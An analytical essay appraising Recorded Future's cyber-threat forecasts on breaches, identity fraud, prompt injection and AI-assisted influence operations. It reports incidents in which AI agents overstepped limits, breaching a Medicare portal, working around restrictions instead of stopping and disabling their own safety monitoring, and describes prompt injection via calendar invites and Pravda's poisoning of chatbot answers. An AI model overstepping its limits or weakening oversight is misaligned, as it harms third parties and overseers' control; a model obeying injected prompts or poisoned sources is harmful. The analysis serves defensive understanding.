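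The spring 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op suggest that attackers did not need AI. According to Recorded Future, the attackers probably impersonated help desk staff and asked for password resets. The company described such techniques as low-cost and high-impact. Insikt Group had correctly identified the help desk as a weak point, but attackers could exploit it with an ordinary phone call.

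The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025 is the best candidate for the one Recorded Future predicted. Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. They often connect it to Salesforce, a SaaS application where they keep customer records. Attackers obtained authentication tokens, which let one application into another without a password, and used them to breach more than 200 companies. Recorded Future describes the incident in its chapter on cybercrime but not in its review of the forecast.

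The breach arguably fits the forecast. It was major, it involved SaaS, and the victims used an AI product in their sales work. The forecast was about the "implementation" of generative AI, not attacks on a model, and companies that adopt AI tools give more outside suppliers access to their data.

The case against attributing the Drift breach to generative AI is stronger, because the attackers needed only the tokens. A calendar or survey tool with the same access to Salesforce would have served them just as well. Recorded Future could have claimed the breach as a successful prediction and did not, which is to its credit if its analysts considered it.

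### Scoring the breach forecast

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, depends heavily on this choice. For a single forecast, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

"Very likely" covers a range in ICD 203, and 90% is a fair value within it. The two readings then give:

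| Does Salesloft Drift count? | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (0.9 − 1)² | 0.01 |
| No, and no other breach qualifies | (0.9 − 0)² | 0.81 |

The forecast is either nearly perfect or much worse than a coin toss, depending on what "result from" means. Insikt Group could have avoided this ambiguity by stating in advance what would count as a major breach and how much AI had to contribute.

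Even the bad score would prove little about calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster still misses one in ten of these forecasts, and averages a score of 0.09 over many of them. A miss is some evidence of overconfidence, because it would be five times as likely from a forecaster whose "90%" events happen half the time. But distinguishing a forecaster who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes a few dozen forecasts, and Recorded Future publishes only seven to nine a year.

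### Synthetic identities in 2026

Recorded Future forecast that identity fraud would shift further from individuals to companies in 2026. It pointed to North Korea's scheme to place IT workers in Western companies under false identities. The FBI indicted 14 North Koreans over the scheme in December 2024. Recorded Future also cited a security company that had hired such a worker and said the applicant had passed background checks and four video interviews. Recorded Future's Insikt Group expected other hostile states and criminals to copy the scheme and extend it to personnel, finance, benefits and the approval of new suppliers.

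To show that the problem was growing, the February 2026 report stated that synthetic identity document fraud rose by 300% in the first quarter of 2025 and that deepfake-enabled fraud had grown more than tenfold since the start of 2024. The first number links to a press release from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. Sumsub's headline limits the 300% to the United States, but Recorded Future left that out. Neither figure comes with a number of cases, so the growth could be from a very small base. A verification company's detections also depend on who its customers are and how well its software works. Both figures concern fraud in general, including opening fake accounts, which is a different crime from getting hired under a false name.

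Official fraud statistics do not isolate AI's contribution either. APWG's report for the third quarter of 2023 cites the FBI's figure of $50.8 billion in losses between October 2013 and December 2022 to business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for money. Almost all of those losses came before ChatGPT was released, so large losses today are not in themselves evidence that attackers used AI.

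Short-term changes are no more helpful. APWG recorded a 57% rise in attempts to obtain wire transfers this way between the second and third quarters of 2025, while the average amount requested fell by 42%, to $48,115. It had reported similar changes in the third quarter of 2023, when attempts rose by 55% and the average request fell by 44%.

By 2026, forging an identity had become easy. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) concludes that voices, faces, documents and live video are cheap to fake convincingly and that attackers use such fakes widely. This supports Insikt Group's companion forecast that AI-made audio and video would "almost certainly" make social engineering more convincing, though that was easy to predict. The report does not show that fake employees have spread to personnel and finance departments, or that countries other than North Korea are placing them.

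The largest relevant case of 2026 was again linked to North Korea. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record, Recorded Future's news site, reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026) that the FBI held a North Korean group responsible. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews. These interviews involved deception around hiring, but they do not show that the scheme has spread to new countries or kinds of job.

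### Malicious prompts in place of malware

Insikt Group's most ambitious AI forecast for 2026 was that malicious prompts would "increasingly replace malware as the preferred intrusion method". Companies now give AI assistants access to email, files and payments, so an attacker who uses prompt injection, for example through a calendar invitation, doesn't need to break into the network or know how to code.

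The comparison with malware is awkward, since attackers often install malware after getting in by other means. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) gives a better idea of the entry methods that prompts would have to displace. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting software flaws, a method that overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon used data from 2025, which provide a baseline for the forecast but don't test it. Verizon also found that the share of employees using unapproved AI tools had tripled to 45%, which gives attackers more AI assistants to target.

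Prompt injection increased in 2026. Check Point Research found that detections of longer malicious prompts, the kind more typical of instructions hidden in content or aimed at AI agents, rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. The figure covers attempts and does not show how many succeeded. The evidence so far gives some support to "increasingly" in the forecast, but none to "preferred".

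The Binance theft comes closest to the risk Insikt Group described when it called AI "the next great attack surface", because the attackers hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argued that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

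The theft fits the forecast exactly if the attackers took control of the tool with a malicious prompt. If they logged in with a stolen account, they used an old method on a new target. In either case, the hijacking was one step in a long operation that also relied on conventional deception.

Other incidents match one of the warning signs Recorded Future listed under this forecast, reports of "uncontrolled tool use by AI agents". By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended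 actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Insikt Group was right to tell defenders to watch for this, but it listed these reports as a sign that outsiders were manipulating AI systems. The companies' disclosures instead describe agents that exceeded their limits while working for their own developers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, without a malicious prompt from an attacker.

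Filtering hostile text out of emails and documents may stop an outsider's prompt, but it does nothing about an agent that oversteps while following a legitimate request. Two of Recorded Future's recommended precautions would help against both problems: limiting each agent's permissions and keeping a person in charge of actions that affect the outside world.

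## Influence operations and election deepfakes

Generative AI has let influence operations publish much more, as Recorded Future expected, but there is little evidence that it has helped them change people's minds. Insikt Group usually acknowledges this when it investigates a single operation, but in the annual reports it sometimes treats the amount of AI content as a sign of influence.

### The forecast for 2024

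In 2023, Recorded Future found little use of AI in influence operations. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates Western news outlets, used AI-written text on one website about US politics. This was a small experiment compared with the 130 web domains that accounts linked to Doppelgänger promoted in the last three months of that year. Empire Dragon, a Chinese network also known as Spamouflage, posted a few AI-made images during Hong Kong's local elections in December.

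Insikt Group was almost certain that Russia and China would try to influence the 2024 US election. It also made the bolder forecast that public awareness of deepfakes and disinformation would be "more disruptive than the aims or activity of adversary-driven campaigns". It added that voters would "likely be conditioned" to dismiss unflattering images or press coverage as AI-made, whether or not they were. Politicians can more easily deny something real once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a benefit scholars call the "liar's dividend".

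### Was the forecast accurate?

Insikt Group graded this forecast "accurate". Recorded Future explained that AI content had made it easier than ever for people to discount real photos and to share images they knew were fake. It linked to one BBC story and two from the technology site 404 Media.

In 2024, people did dismiss a real photo as fake. That August, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a picture of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit (Joffe-Block, 2024, *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally...*). Journalists from several news organisations had seen the crowd, and Harris's campaign put it at 15,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo...* (2024). AAP's *US candidate Kamala Harris's rally crowd photos not altered with AI* describes Facebook posts that made the same accusation and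 cited a reflection in an aircraft engine as proof that nobody was there.

404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes a fake picture of a girl and a puppy in a flood, which a Republican national committeewoman defended even though she knew it was fake. 404 Media's *Viral ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Came From Facebook Group...* traces an AI image of a tent camp to a group of Malaysian enthusiasts. People shared the image more than 50 million times, and Allyn (2024) noted that the concern was about its origins, not whether it was real.

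Neither story involves anyone rejecting a real image. The Helene case even runs counter to Insikt Group's prediction that awareness of fakes would make voters too suspicious, since people recognised a fake and did not care.

The comparison with foreign campaigns is harder to judge, because Insikt Group did not measure the disruption on either side. Its research supports the forecast somewhat, since most of the foreign campaigns it studied attracted little attention. A false claim by a presidential candidate almost certainly reached more Americans than a typical Russian video. But politicians argued about crowd sizes long before AI could generate images, and Trump might have disputed this one anyway. To show that awareness of deepfakes was the cause, researchers would need to test whether voters who have just read about deepfakes reject more real photos than voters who have not.

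The forecast also left out Americans who made or spread fakes. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Taylor Swift gave AI-generated images and misinformation as one reason for endorsing Harris. These fakes had a political effect without a foreign campaign or excessive suspicion, though almost certainly not the effect their makers wanted. "Plausible, with one good example" would have been a fairer grade for the forecast than "accurate".

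### How five operations used AI

An influence operation's output (how much it publishes) is easy to confuse with its reach (how many real people see the material) and its persuasion (whether they think or act differently as a result). AI directly increases output. The table gives the reported scale of five operations that used AI in 2024. Most of the figures come from Recorded Future, but the Finnish software company CheckFirst counted Overload's targets and the resulting fact-checks.

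| Operation | Link to a state | Use of AI | Output or size | Signs of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut | Russia | Voiceovers and images for fake news videos | Over 500 accounts | Very little engagement |
| Overload | Russia | Voiceovers and some images | Over 800 organisations targeted | About 250 fact-checking articles |
| Meliorator | Russia | Realistic personas for fake accounts | – | – |
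| Emerald Divide | Iran | Deepfakes and content tailored to Israeli politics | At least 7 main accounts and 250 others | Posters seen in Israel |
| CopyCop | Russia | Rewriting real news with a political slant | Over 19,000 articles | Little or no social media amplification by June 2024 |

The US Department of Justice said that the Russian state media organisation RT used software called Meliorator to create and run large numbers of fake accounts.

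Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) gives the clearest example of the gap between producing content and persuading people. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company that the US government accuses of running another influence operation, Doppelgänger, very likely used the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs to narrate Undercut's videos. Insikt Group judged that Undercut had very likely had minimal impact on public opinion. Two months later, the annual report used Undercut to illustrate how Russia was making its content more persuasive. It did not repeat the judgement about Undercut's impact, but it acknowledged that AI campaigns in general had failed to make their content believable.

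Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that Doppelgänger's operators had used ChatGPT, through Russian and Czech proxy services, to produce material for the social media site 9gag. This evidence is valuable because OpenAI can see what people ask its models to write. Insikt Group later concluded that the 9gag posts belonged to Undercut. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) also describes Undercut as a parallel operation that uses AI-edited videos and images.

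Operation Overload mainly targets journalists and fact-checkers. According to Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), it floods them with requests to verify fake stories. This wastes their time, and some may publicise the stories by debunking them. Its efforts around the French elections and the Paris Olympics attracted little public or media attention, but the 250 fact-checking articles show that it did occupy some of the people it was trying to distract.

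Insikt Group argued that an influence operation can succeed without being believed, because filling the internet with junk can be an aim in itself. This is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since the operation succeeds if people believe a fake and also if fact-checkers have to debunk it. A better test would be how many hours fact-checkers lost and which investigations they dropped. AI's contribution is also unclear, since a person can easily write an email asking a newsroom to check a video.

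### When volume might matter

CopyCop is the best example of AI increasing the output of influence operations. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* describes a network of fake news sites that used an LLM to rewrite articles from real outlets with a political bias. The Next Web (2024) reported that the operators told the LLM to use a cynical tone towards the US government, big corporations and NATO.

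Sources disagree on how much CopyCop published. The Next Web reports a total of more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* gives the same number as a monthly figure. Neither figure measures readership. In May 2024, the operators registered 120 new websites in three days to cover the US election. By early June, their new AI content had received little or no amplification on social media, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*.

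The best argument for worrying about volume anyway is that an operation can benefit from a single viral fake. If one fake in a thousand goes viral, increasing output from 1,000 fakes to 10,000 raises the expected number of viral fakes from one to ten. This assumes that the extra fakes are as good as the first thousand and that platforms do not catch a larger share of them.

In early 2025, an Overload video disparaging the US Agency for International Development (USAID) went viral. Recorded Future (2025) cited it as evidence that the network could still reach a wide audience. A year later, Recorded Future wrote that most influence campaigns gain little traction, but that rare successes, such as the false claim that USAID paid celebrities to support Ukraine, probably justify the continued investment.

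CopyCop also shows how operators can avoid AI companies' scrutiny. Recorded Future (2025) found that the network was probably running two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 itself. OpenAI can ban a customer and publish what it finds in that customer's account, but nobody can monitor a model on an operator's own computer in the same way. If more operations switch to self-hosted models, a fall in the number that AI companies expose would not mean that fewer were using AI. Still, Insikt Group saw only marginal improvements in CopyCop's methods, so self-hosting did not transform the operation. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reports that the network also used deepfakes and fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers, and that social media influencers routinely spread its stories.

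The network-analysis company Graphika reached a similar conclusion in its report *Cheap Tricks*. It found that AI helped influence operations produce more content faster, but quality stayed low and the operations did not become more sophisticated, as researchers had expected. Graphika's case studies include CopyCop, Doppelgänger, Spamouflage, Overload and Undercut, so the report is a second assessment of largely the same operations rather than a separate sample. All of them were well documented, so the case studies exclude any operation good enough to escape notice.

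### Did Emerald Divide influence Israelis?

Insikt Group's one strong claim about persuasion was that Emerald Divide, an Iran-aligned network, had "likely succeeded" in influencing its Israeli audience. It cited anti-government protests and posters in the area the network was targeting.

The Emerald Divide network took both sides of an argument. Accounts posing as Israeli rabbis published deepfakes with anti-LGBTQ+ content, and other accounts in the network criticised them. Recorded Future's *Iran-Aligned Emerald Divide Influence Campaign Evolves to Exploit Israel-Hamas Conflict* dates the campaign to 2021 and notes that Microsoft and Israel's security agency had also identified parts of it. CyberScoop's *How an Iranian-linked influence campaign pivoted after Oct. 7 attack on Israel* explains that the network aimed to get Israelis to act offline as well as argue online.

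The protests are weak evidence that the influence operation worked, because protests on the same subjects would probably have happened without Iran's help. Israelis had many reasons of their own to protest against their government, and the network chose subjects they already cared about. CyberScoop describes how one persona built its messages on news of a possible ceasefire and hostage deal.

The protests should do little to change anyone's opinion of the network's influence. For illustration, if an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the network has real influence, and protests were certain with that influence and 95% likely without it, seeing protests should raise the estimate to about 31%. The result will be similar whenever protests were very likely anyway.

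The posters are better evidence. If they carried the network's own designs or slogans, somebody in Israel had put up its material, which is more than most influence operations achieve. But that person might have been paid, and the posters do not show that passers-by changed their views. They also do not show that AI was responsible for this result, since the network was active before convincing AI tools were widely available.

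Insikt Group was more cautious in Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections*. The report forecast that Russia-linked operations would very likely grow in volume before Moldova's September 2025 vote, but noted limited evidence that they had meaningfully changed how people voted. The same distinction between activity and effect should apply to Emerald Divide.

### Less public reporting in the United States

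In January 2025, Recorded Future forecast that efforts to limit political AI content would "likely be deprioritized" in the coming years, and that public reporting in the United States on networks of fake accounts would decline. It cited President Trump's first-day executive order against federal labelling of domestic speech as misinformation or disinformation. It also argued that social media platforms and hosting companies would matter more than the government, because they decide which accounts to remove.

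The forecast was right about the government. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation that April. The executive order had already signalled the change when Recorded Future published the forecast, which made it easier to predict.

Government reporting had lost two of its main sources, but researchers and companies kept publishing, so whether "public reporting" declined depends on whose reporting the phrase covers. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* examines Iranian messages on the social network Bluesky and cites research by Microsoft, the analysis company Cyabra and The New York Times on Iran's wider campaign aimed at the United States. In July, Recorded Future (2026) covered Iran's use of AI to exaggerate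 its military effectiveness and fabricate support for the regime.

Private research can't fully replace the government's. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and the FBI can obtain records with a warrant, while outside researchers mostly infer who runs a network from its public behaviour. Insikt Group relied on a Justice Department affidavit to help link Undercut to the SDA. Fewer such disclosures will make it harder to attribute operations with confidence, even if the number of published reports stays the same.

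CSIS also reports that after the US and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, narratives from Iranian accounts drew an estimated 224 million views and more than 126,000 engagements, such as likes and replies, or about one engagement for every 1,800 views. These figures are not limited to AI-made content, and views do not show that anyone was persuaded, but they suggest that some foreign campaigns reach large audiences.

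### Influencing what chatbots say

Recorded Future forecast that in 2026 attackers would "very likely move" from manipulating search results to manipulating AI answers, and added that pro-Russian operators already seemed to be testing this. Its note *Emerging AI Threats* goes further, claiming that Pravda, a Russia-linked network of sites that pose as news outlets, already systematically feeds chatbots pro-Russian narratives through these sites and by manipulating trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

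The technique can work in two ways. AI developers train their models on many web pages, so a network that publishes the same claim thousands of times might affect what a model learns. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and if hardly anyone except Pravda has written about a rumour, a chatbot that looks it up may find mostly Pravda's articles. The second route is easier for an operator, who does not have to outweigh everything else in the training data or wait for a new model.

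Because of this difference, two sound audits of the same chatbot could reach opposite conclusions. An auditor who asks about obscure false stories that appear mainly on Pravda sites is likely to get many bad answers, which show how the chatbot handles its weakest subjects. An auditor who asks ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine will probably get few, because reliable reporting is plentiful, and that result is closer to what most users experience. Auditors also need to separate answers that repeat a false claim from those that cite a Pravda page to debunk it.

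Recorded Future did not give a rate of either kind, so its description of Pravda is evidence of what the network is trying to do rather than how well it works. The number of articles on the network's sites measures output, as does CopyCop's 19,000. Recorded Future named a better indicator in its forecast, which is biased AI answers that researchers can link to a coordinated campaign. But a biased answer only matters if people ask the question and believe the reply.
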